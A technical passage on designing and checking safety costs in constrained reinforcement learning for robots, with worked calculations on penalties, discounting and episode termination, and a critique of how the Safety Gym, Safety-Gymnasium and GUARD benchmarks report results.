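The table compares two three-step paths, where $g$ is the signed distance from the unsafe set in metres. The summed cost adds $0.2 - g$ for each step at which the robot is within 0.2 m of the set or inside it. The last column uses $\gamma = 0.9$. The figures are calculated from the formulas.

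| Path | Signed distances | Summed cost | Smallest distance | Discounted value at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts through the edge | 0.4, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Stays 0.1 m clear | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

We calculate the discounted value of the first path backward from its last step, which has a value of 0.4. The middle step has a value of $0.1 \times (-0.1) + 0.9 \times (-0.1) = -0.1$, and the first has a value of $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times (-0.1) = -0.05$. The summed cost is the same for both paths, while the worst-moment value is negative only for the path with a violation.

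Discounting makes this value too high when a violation is far off. If the robot is 0.4 m clear at every step until it goes 0.1 m inside the unsafe set $k$ steps later, its value is $0.4 - 0.5\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is positive when the violation is more than 22 steps away, so the critic labels the state safe. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the value is already negative 223 steps before the violation. The designer needs a discount factor high enough to give the robot time to stop or turn.

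A worst-moment value also doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. A robot 0.1 m inside the unsafe set has a value of −0.1 whether it leaves at once or stays for 500 steps, so leaving sooner doesn't improve the value. A sum is the better measure for heat or radiation, where harm builds up with exposure.

### Results from reachability-based methods

Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then trained on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. According to Hsu and colleagues, the usual grid-based methods are practical only up to about five variables, because computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

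A robot can often maximise its worst clearance by never moving. Hsu and colleagues therefore extended the method to *reach-avoid* problems, in which the robot has to reach a target without first entering the unsafe set. An exact solution to their discounted version never labels a failing state as successful, and the set of states it accepts approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A neural network only approximates that solution, so Hsu and colleagues add a supervisor that checks the learned policy's actions against a model. Anyone who implements both methods should check the sign of $g$, because the paper defines $g$ as positive in unsafe states but restates the earlier update in a form that needs $g$ to be positive in safe ones.

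RC-PPO, an algorithm by So and colleagues, combines a worst-moment rule with a sum. It adds to the state a flag that records whether the robot has ever been unsafe and a remaining allowance for a running cost such as energy. It learns a policy for a range of allowances, then searches for the smallest allowance that still lets the robot reach its goal safely. In simulation, it reached goals about as often as the best competing methods, with up to 57% lower running cost.

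With the flag, two policies that cannot reach the goal can receive the same value even if one of them is unsafe. The theory assumes that each action has a single predictable outcome, but RC-PPO still had the lowest running cost when the researchers added noise to the controls.

A cost summed over time, like one based on the worst moment, can show whether safety is possible. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cost that accumulates over time and proves that its best total is negative at exactly the states from which the system can reach a given target set. An indicator cost has a similar property for avoidance, since its lowest possible total is zero exactly when the robot can stay out of the region. However, an indicator total does not measure how much clearance the robot will have.

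### Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward

Instead of using constrained algorithms, many projects subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward at each violation. This is the same as fixing the Lagrange multiplier in advance. It makes most sense when the robot must never enter the unsafe set, because all penalties above a certain size then lead to the same optimal policy.

That size follows from comparing the worst safe path with the best unsafe one. Suppose the reward per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the robot is in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. Staying safe is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose also that any action that makes a violation unavoidable leads to one within $H$ steps. Taking such an action is worth at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma) - \gamma^H C$. The safe choice is always better if

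$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^H}.$$

The table applies this formula to rewards between 0 and 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Steps before an unavoidable violation, $H$ | Penalty that is always large enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 165 |
| 100 | 273 |
| 500 | 15,200 |

A robot that needs 2 seconds to brake and acts every 0.04 seconds has $H = 50$ on a straight approach to a wall. The aeroplane in LaValle's cave could have a much larger $H$. Widening the hazard region to include states from which a collision is unavoidable reduces $H$ and allows a much smaller penalty.

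These values are upper bounds, and a much smaller penalty often works. With the earlier patch of radius 0.3 m, a robot that drives around the edge travels 0.09 m further than one that drives through the centre. If the robot earns a reward of 1 per metre of progress and continues to new goals, the shortcut gains it about 0.09. Driving through the centre takes 30 steps, so a penalty of just over 0.003 per step outweighs that gain, ignoring discounting.

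The penalty must be larger when a shortcut only sometimes causes a violation. If a violation occurs once in 100 attempts, the expected penalty is $C/100$, so the bound for $H = 50$ rises from 165 to about 16,500. No finite penalty rules out every risk if the robot can always choose a slightly smaller risk for the same gain.

### What very large penalties do to learning

An enormous penalty, though the simplest choice, forces the critic to represent ordinary rewards and rare, very large losses on the same scale. Many PPO implementations also divide their estimates of how good each action was by the standard deviation within the batch. If 1% of the actions in a batch receive a penalty of 165, the standard deviation is about 16, and a difference in reward of 1 shrinks to 0.06. With a penalty of 15,200, it shrinks to 0.0007, and the policy gets almost no information about its task from that batch.

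Sootla and colleagues varied Sauté's penalty $n$ on the double pendulum, where ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The average cost stayed close to 38 at every value they tried, under the limit of 40.

| Penalty per step after exceeding the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 |
| 10 | 71.7 |
| 100 | 79.3 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 |

They attribute the decline at the largest values to numerical problems, and note that the differences are not large. Even a penalty of zero kept the average cost within the limit, because the agent still lost all its normal reward once the allowance ran out.

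So and colleagues also found that a heavier fixed weight on costs made robots reach their goals less often. The same weight multiplied both the penalty for unsafe states and the running cost of energy, so their result does not show how much of the decline came from the safety penalty. In a separate test, they searched many combinations of weights for PPO, and none matched RC-PPO on both reach rate and running cost. Together with Achiam and colleagues' experiment on fixed penalties, these results suggest choosing the smallest penalty that works rather than the largest possible.

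### Ending the episode at a violation

Ending an episode as soon as the robot enters the unsafe set is realistic if the violation would destroy the robot. But an indicator cost on the unsafe set then adds up to at most 1 per episode, so a limit of 25, or even 1, permits a violation in every episode. Allowing violations in at most 1% of episodes requires a limit of 0.01.

Discounting weakens even that limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 200 has a discounted cost of 0.13, and one after step 458 has a discounted cost below 0.01. A robot that crashed once in every episode, but always after step 458, would therefore meet a discounted limit of 0.01. The designer should apply this limit to the undiscounted total.

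Ending the episode early also affects the reward. If the robot earns 1 per step, crashing with 500 steps left penalizes it by 500. If the reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal, crashing can score better than finishing. A robot that needs 60 steps to reach the goal scores −60, while one that crashes after 10 steps scores −10, so the crash needs a penalty of more than 50 to be the worse choice.

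The fixed-penalty formula changes in the same way. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $H = 50$, ending the episode at a crash lowers the sufficient penalty from 165 to 65, because the crash now also loses the agent its future reward. For rewards between −1 and 0, the sufficient penalty stays at 165.

A margin can make crashing attractive even when the reward is positive. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 0.5 for each step in the margin and 1 for a violation, which ends the episode. With 500 steps remaining, it needs 40 steps to leave the margin but three to reach the unsafe set. It earns a reward of 0.02 per step outside the margin and none inside it.

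| Choice | Future cost | Future reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the margin | 20 | 9.2 |
| Crash | 2.5 | 0 |

Leaving is better than crashing only while the Lagrange multiplier is below about 0.53. With a cost limit of 10, a robot that leaves exceeds the limit, while one that crashes stays within it. The algorithm then raises the multiplier, which makes crashing more attractive. The spaceships in Dalal and colleagues' experiment may have faced the same choice under a fixed penalty.

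One solution is to add a final cost for the steps that the crash cuts off, as though the robot had stayed in the unsafe set until the time limit. The crash in the table would then have a cost of about 500 instead of 2.5, and a limit of 25 would permit such a crash in at most one episode in 20. Another solution is to give the violation its own indicator cost and a separate limit of 0.01, so that a lower cost in the margin can't offset a crash.

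In a simulator, the designer can also let the episode continue after a violation. The total cost then counts every violation, and the robot gets practice at leaving the unsafe set. But if a real violation would destroy the robot, a policy trained this way may collect reward after a crash that a real robot could not. Setting the reward to zero after the first violation prevents this, provided ordinary rewards are positive.

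## Testing whether a cost function measures what it should

Reshaping a cost function changes the total cost that the training software logs, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. For example, suppose a robot moves at 0.02 m per step and passes 0.3 m from the centre of a patch of radius 0.2 m, so it commits no violation. Its total indicator cost is 0 with no margin and 18 with a margin of 0.15 m.

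The cost used for training should therefore be separate from the measure used to report safety, so that reshaping the cost does not change the measure. The simplest such measure is the number of violations, which the simulator counts as steps the agent spends in an unsafe set. The designer fixes this set before the first training run and does not use the count in training. Ray and colleagues describe a precedent in a 2017 set of grid-world tests, where the agent learns from a visible reward while a hidden performance function measures whether it did the task safely.

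### Two measures, two rankings

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues reported violations and total distance-based cost for the safe pendulum and two other tasks. They compared ten learning methods, including their own, SAMBA, which learns a model of the system and limits the cost of the worst episodes. The table gives some of their test results in thousands, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The double pendulum is the pair of jointed rods on a cart.

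| Method | Pendulum: violations | Pendulum: total cost | Double pendulum: violations | Double pendulum: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, unconstrained | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10 | 23 |
| PPO, unconstrained | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 35 |
| CPO | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety-constrained TRPO | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| SAMBA | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 1.4 |

On the pendulum, CPO had a lower total cost than unconstrained TRPO but more violations. It had the most violations of all ten methods, although four had a higher total cost. On the double pendulum, CPO had about half as many violations as safety-constrained TRPO but nearly twice the cost.

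The two measures can disagree because the total also includes cost from steps in the margin. If the pendulum's cost peaks at 1, as in the later papers that use it, each step in the unsafe set adds between 0.9 and 1 to the total. CPO's violations then account for almost all of its total, with at most about 270 coming from the margin. At least 500 of TRPO's total comes from the margin (calculated from the table, allowing for rounding). TRPO therefore accumulated more cost than CPO in states that the designers had classed as safe.

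The difference between CPO and TRPO on the pendulum is weak evidence about the algorithms, because the paper used only three seeds and gives no measure of spread for these results. If violations had a standard deviation of 500 across seeds, the difference between two three-seed averages would have a standard error of about 400, which is as large as the observed gap. The paper's main claim depends less on the choice of measure, since SAMBA had the lowest figure on both measures in all three tasks.

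These totals are also hard to convert into rates. The paper reports 10,000 test samples per seed, but PPO's total cost on the double pendulum is 35,000, or 3.5 per sample. Either the cost on that task is not capped at 1 or the totals cover more than 10,000 steps.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues report total cost during training but not violations. On the pendulum, TRPO accumulated a cost of about 110,000 and SAMBA about 10. Most of that difference comes from the length of training, because TRPO used a million samples and SAMBA used 1,600. Per sample, TRPO's cost was about 18 times higher. The total matters more if every violation damages a real robot, but the cost per sample is a better guide to how cautiously the agent explored.

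### Checks before training

The designer can find many errors before training anything, using the simulator and a few hand-written controllers.

| Check | A bad result |
|---|---|
| Map the cost over the state space | Part of the unsafe set has no cost, or the start or goal has one |
| Multiply the cost at the goal by the number of steps the agent must stay there | The total exceeds the limit without any violations |
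| Add up the cost of hand-made safe and unsafe paths | A safe path costs more than an unsafe one |
| Look for a controller that does the task within the limit | Every controller that reaches the goal exceeds the limit |
| Run a controller that does nothing | It scores better than a competent one once the cost is subtracted |

A map can show only two state variables at a time, so the designer should draw it for several values of the others, especially speed. Two percentages summarise the map: the share of unsafe states with no cost, which should be zero, and the share of safe states with a cost. In the safe pendulum task, 26% of safe angles have a cost (calculated from the published angles). Cowen-Rivers and colleagues drew such maps for their exploration bonus, with the unsafe set outlined. A similar map of the safety cost would have shown that the goal has a cost of 0.5 per step.

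For the third check, the designer should include paths that the cost function seems likely to score wrongly, such as a fast crossing of the patch or a long wait near it. The figures in the next table are all calculated, using an indicator cost with a 0.15 m margin around a patch of radius 0.2 m. The robot moves at 0.02 m per step except where stated.

| Path | Violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 0.40 m from the centre | 0 | 0 |
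| Passes 0.25 m from the centre | 0 | 24.5 |
| Waits 0.30 m from the centre for 50 steps, then leaves | 0 | 55 |
| Clips the patch, 0.19 m from the centre | 6.2 | 29.4 |
| Drives through the centre at double speed | 10 | 17.5 |

The safe path has a higher cost than the unsafe one in three of the six possible safe-unsafe pairs. A cost limit of 25 rules out the harmless wait but allows the drive through the centre. A second indicator cost, applied only to the unsafe set and given its own limit, would rank the paths correctly.

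The fourth check is needed because a constrained algorithm will keep training even when no policy can meet the limit. In *GUARD*, for example, Zhao and colleagues set a limit of zero for every constrained method, and CPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching it. The final costs alone do not show whether the algorithms failed or the tasks made some violations unavoidable. A scripted controller that finished the same tasks without violations would show that they were avoidable. If writing one is too difficult, the designer can train an agent on the cost alone, but an agent that meets the limit by standing still does not show that the task can be completed within it.

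For the last check, the designer compares a competent controller with one that stands still. Suppose the competent controller earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 10, while standing still gives zero reward and zero cost. Standing still scores better whenever the Lagrange multiplier exceeds $20/10 = 2$. A wide margin can raise the multiplier above 2 in a single update, as in the earlier example with eight patches.

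### Checks after training

A count of violations does not distinguish one long stay in the unsafe set from many brief touches. The designer should also report the share of episodes with at least one violation, the greatest depth reached inside the unsafe set, and the worst episode. On the double pendulum, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues found that three of the ten methods met a limit on the average cost, but only SAMBA also met the limit on the worst episodes.

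If $n$ independent test episodes contain no violations, the true share of episodes with a violation could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 100 episodes without a violation, the true rate could therefore still be about 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes, all without a violation.

Choosing the best of several policies by their test results makes those results less reliable. Suppose ten policies each commit a violation in 2% of episodes, and the designer tests each one on 100 episodes. The chance that at least one of them shows no violations is about 76%. The designer should test the chosen policy again on new episodes and report only the second result.

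If training will happen on a physical robot, violations during training matter as well as those of the final policy. The results should also include the agent's reward, along with the rewards of a policy that does nothing and of an unconstrained agent. Ray and colleagues trained unconstrained agents partly to show that their tasks were not trivially safe. If the unconstrained agent already meets the limit, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the constraint works.

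Finally, the designer should vary the region's width, its position and the cost limit, while keeping the definition of a violation fixed unless the hazard moves. If violations do not fall as the margin widens, the agent may be unable to control its path well enough, or it may be crossing the margin quickly to reduce its cost. Moving the hazard can also reveal coding errors. Suppose the pendulum's unsafe set covers angles between 20° and 30° on one side of upright. If the set is moved to the same angles on the other side, the agent should learn a mirror image of its earlier behaviour, because gravity and the motor act equally on both sides. A clear difference in violations suggests that the code handles positive and negative angles differently.

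Testing every combination of five widths, five positions and four limits with five seeds takes 500 training runs, while varying one setting at a time from a shared baseline takes 60. The smaller set of runs can miss interactions between settings, such as a wide margin that stops the robot only when the limit is strict, so the designer may want to add a few of the most demanding combinations.

### What the benchmarks report

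Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD all report reward and cost, but they summarise them differently.

| Suite | Reward | Cost after training | Cost during training | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Average per episode | Average per episode | Average per step over all training | 3 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Average divided by PPO's | Average divided by the limit of 25 | Share of results in bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe" | 3 |
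| GUARD | Average per episode | Average per episode | Average per step over all training | 2 |

None of these measures shows the depth of a violation, the worst episode, or the share of episodes that contain one. If a designer reshapes Safety Gym's default cost, the reported average no longer counts unsafe steps unless the software also logs the original indicator.

The bands in Safety-Gymnasium show instability that an average over training would hide. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian had more results at both extremes than CPO, whose costs stayed closer to the limit. A per-step average can also make a dangerous start look minor if the run is long. If a robot commits 10,000 violations in its first million steps and none in the next nine million, its average violation rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

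To compare algorithms across tasks, Ray and colleagues divide an agent's excess cost over the limit by unconstrained PPO's excess on the same task. The same excess therefore gives a lower score on tasks where PPO is more dangerous. For example, an agent whose cost is 10 over a limit of 25 scores 0.4 if PPO's cost is 50, but 0.04 if PPO's cost is 250.

They also rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it. This suits a strict safety requirement, but it can favour agents that have learned nothing. On the tasks with Doggo, the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit by 0.021 times as much as PPO did, but its reward rounded to zero. CPO earned 0.552 times PPO's reward and exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. Neither PPO-Lagrangian nor CPO learned to walk safely, though PPO-Lagrangian would look successful if judged on cost alone.

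The same problem appears in Safety-Gymnasium. On Doggo's easier Goal task, two algorithms have a normalised reward of 0.00 and a normalised cost of 0.00. On the Racecar's easier Push task, PPO-Lagrangian has zero cost and a reward of −0.40. The zero costs are approximate, because a cost that rounds to 0.00 could represent up to 0.125 unsafe steps per episode, or one every eight episodes.

### Rechecking published results

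The implementation differences mentioned earlier can change whether an agent is judged safe. Ji and colleagues compared their software with earlier versions on ten tasks. On three of them, the PPO-Lagrangian agent met the cost limit in either their version or OpenAI's, but not both. On the Point robot's easier Goal task, the average cost was 1.50 times the limit in their version and 0.77 times the limit in OpenAI's.

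Their comparison also summarises each implementation with a single ratio, the average normalised reward divided by the average normalised cost. Averaging the cost can hide violations. CPO exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks, but low costs on the speed-limit tasks brought its average across the ten tasks down to 0.90 times the limit. The ratio also rises when an agent gives up reward to be more cautious than the limit requires. PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 and CPO 0.56, although PPO-Lagrangian earned less reward on average (0.44 against 0.50), because its average cost was even further below the limit.

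Published results can also help check a cost's definition. Ji and colleagues describe the cost in their speed-limit tasks as the size of the robot's velocity, which would make it continuous. But the highest average cost on any of these tasks is 39.23 times the cost limit, or about 981. If episodes last 1,000 steps, as they do in Safety Gym, this fits a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The code would settle the question, and a designer should read it before choosing a new cost limit.

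GUARD's comparison of easy and hard obstacles has a different weakness. Zhao and colleagues replaced eight stationary hazards with eight "ghosts" that move towards the robot. They report that most algorithms behaved more safely with the ghosts, and conclude that the algorithms are resilient to harder constraints. But they measured safety by dividing each algorithm's cost by that of unconstrained TRPO, which rose with the ghosts. If TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 150 while another algorithm's rises from 20 to 30, the second algorithm's normalised cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2, even though its actual cost rises by 50%. The unnormalised costs are needed to support the claim.

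GUARD's measure of cost during training also puts some methods at a disadvantage. Two of them, the safety layer described earlier and a related one, run unconstrained TRPO for the first third of training to collect data. If TRPO's cost is steady over training, their average cost per step cannot fall below about a third of TRPO's, even with no violations afterwards. Reporting the cost of this warm-up period separately would show how well the correction works once it is active.
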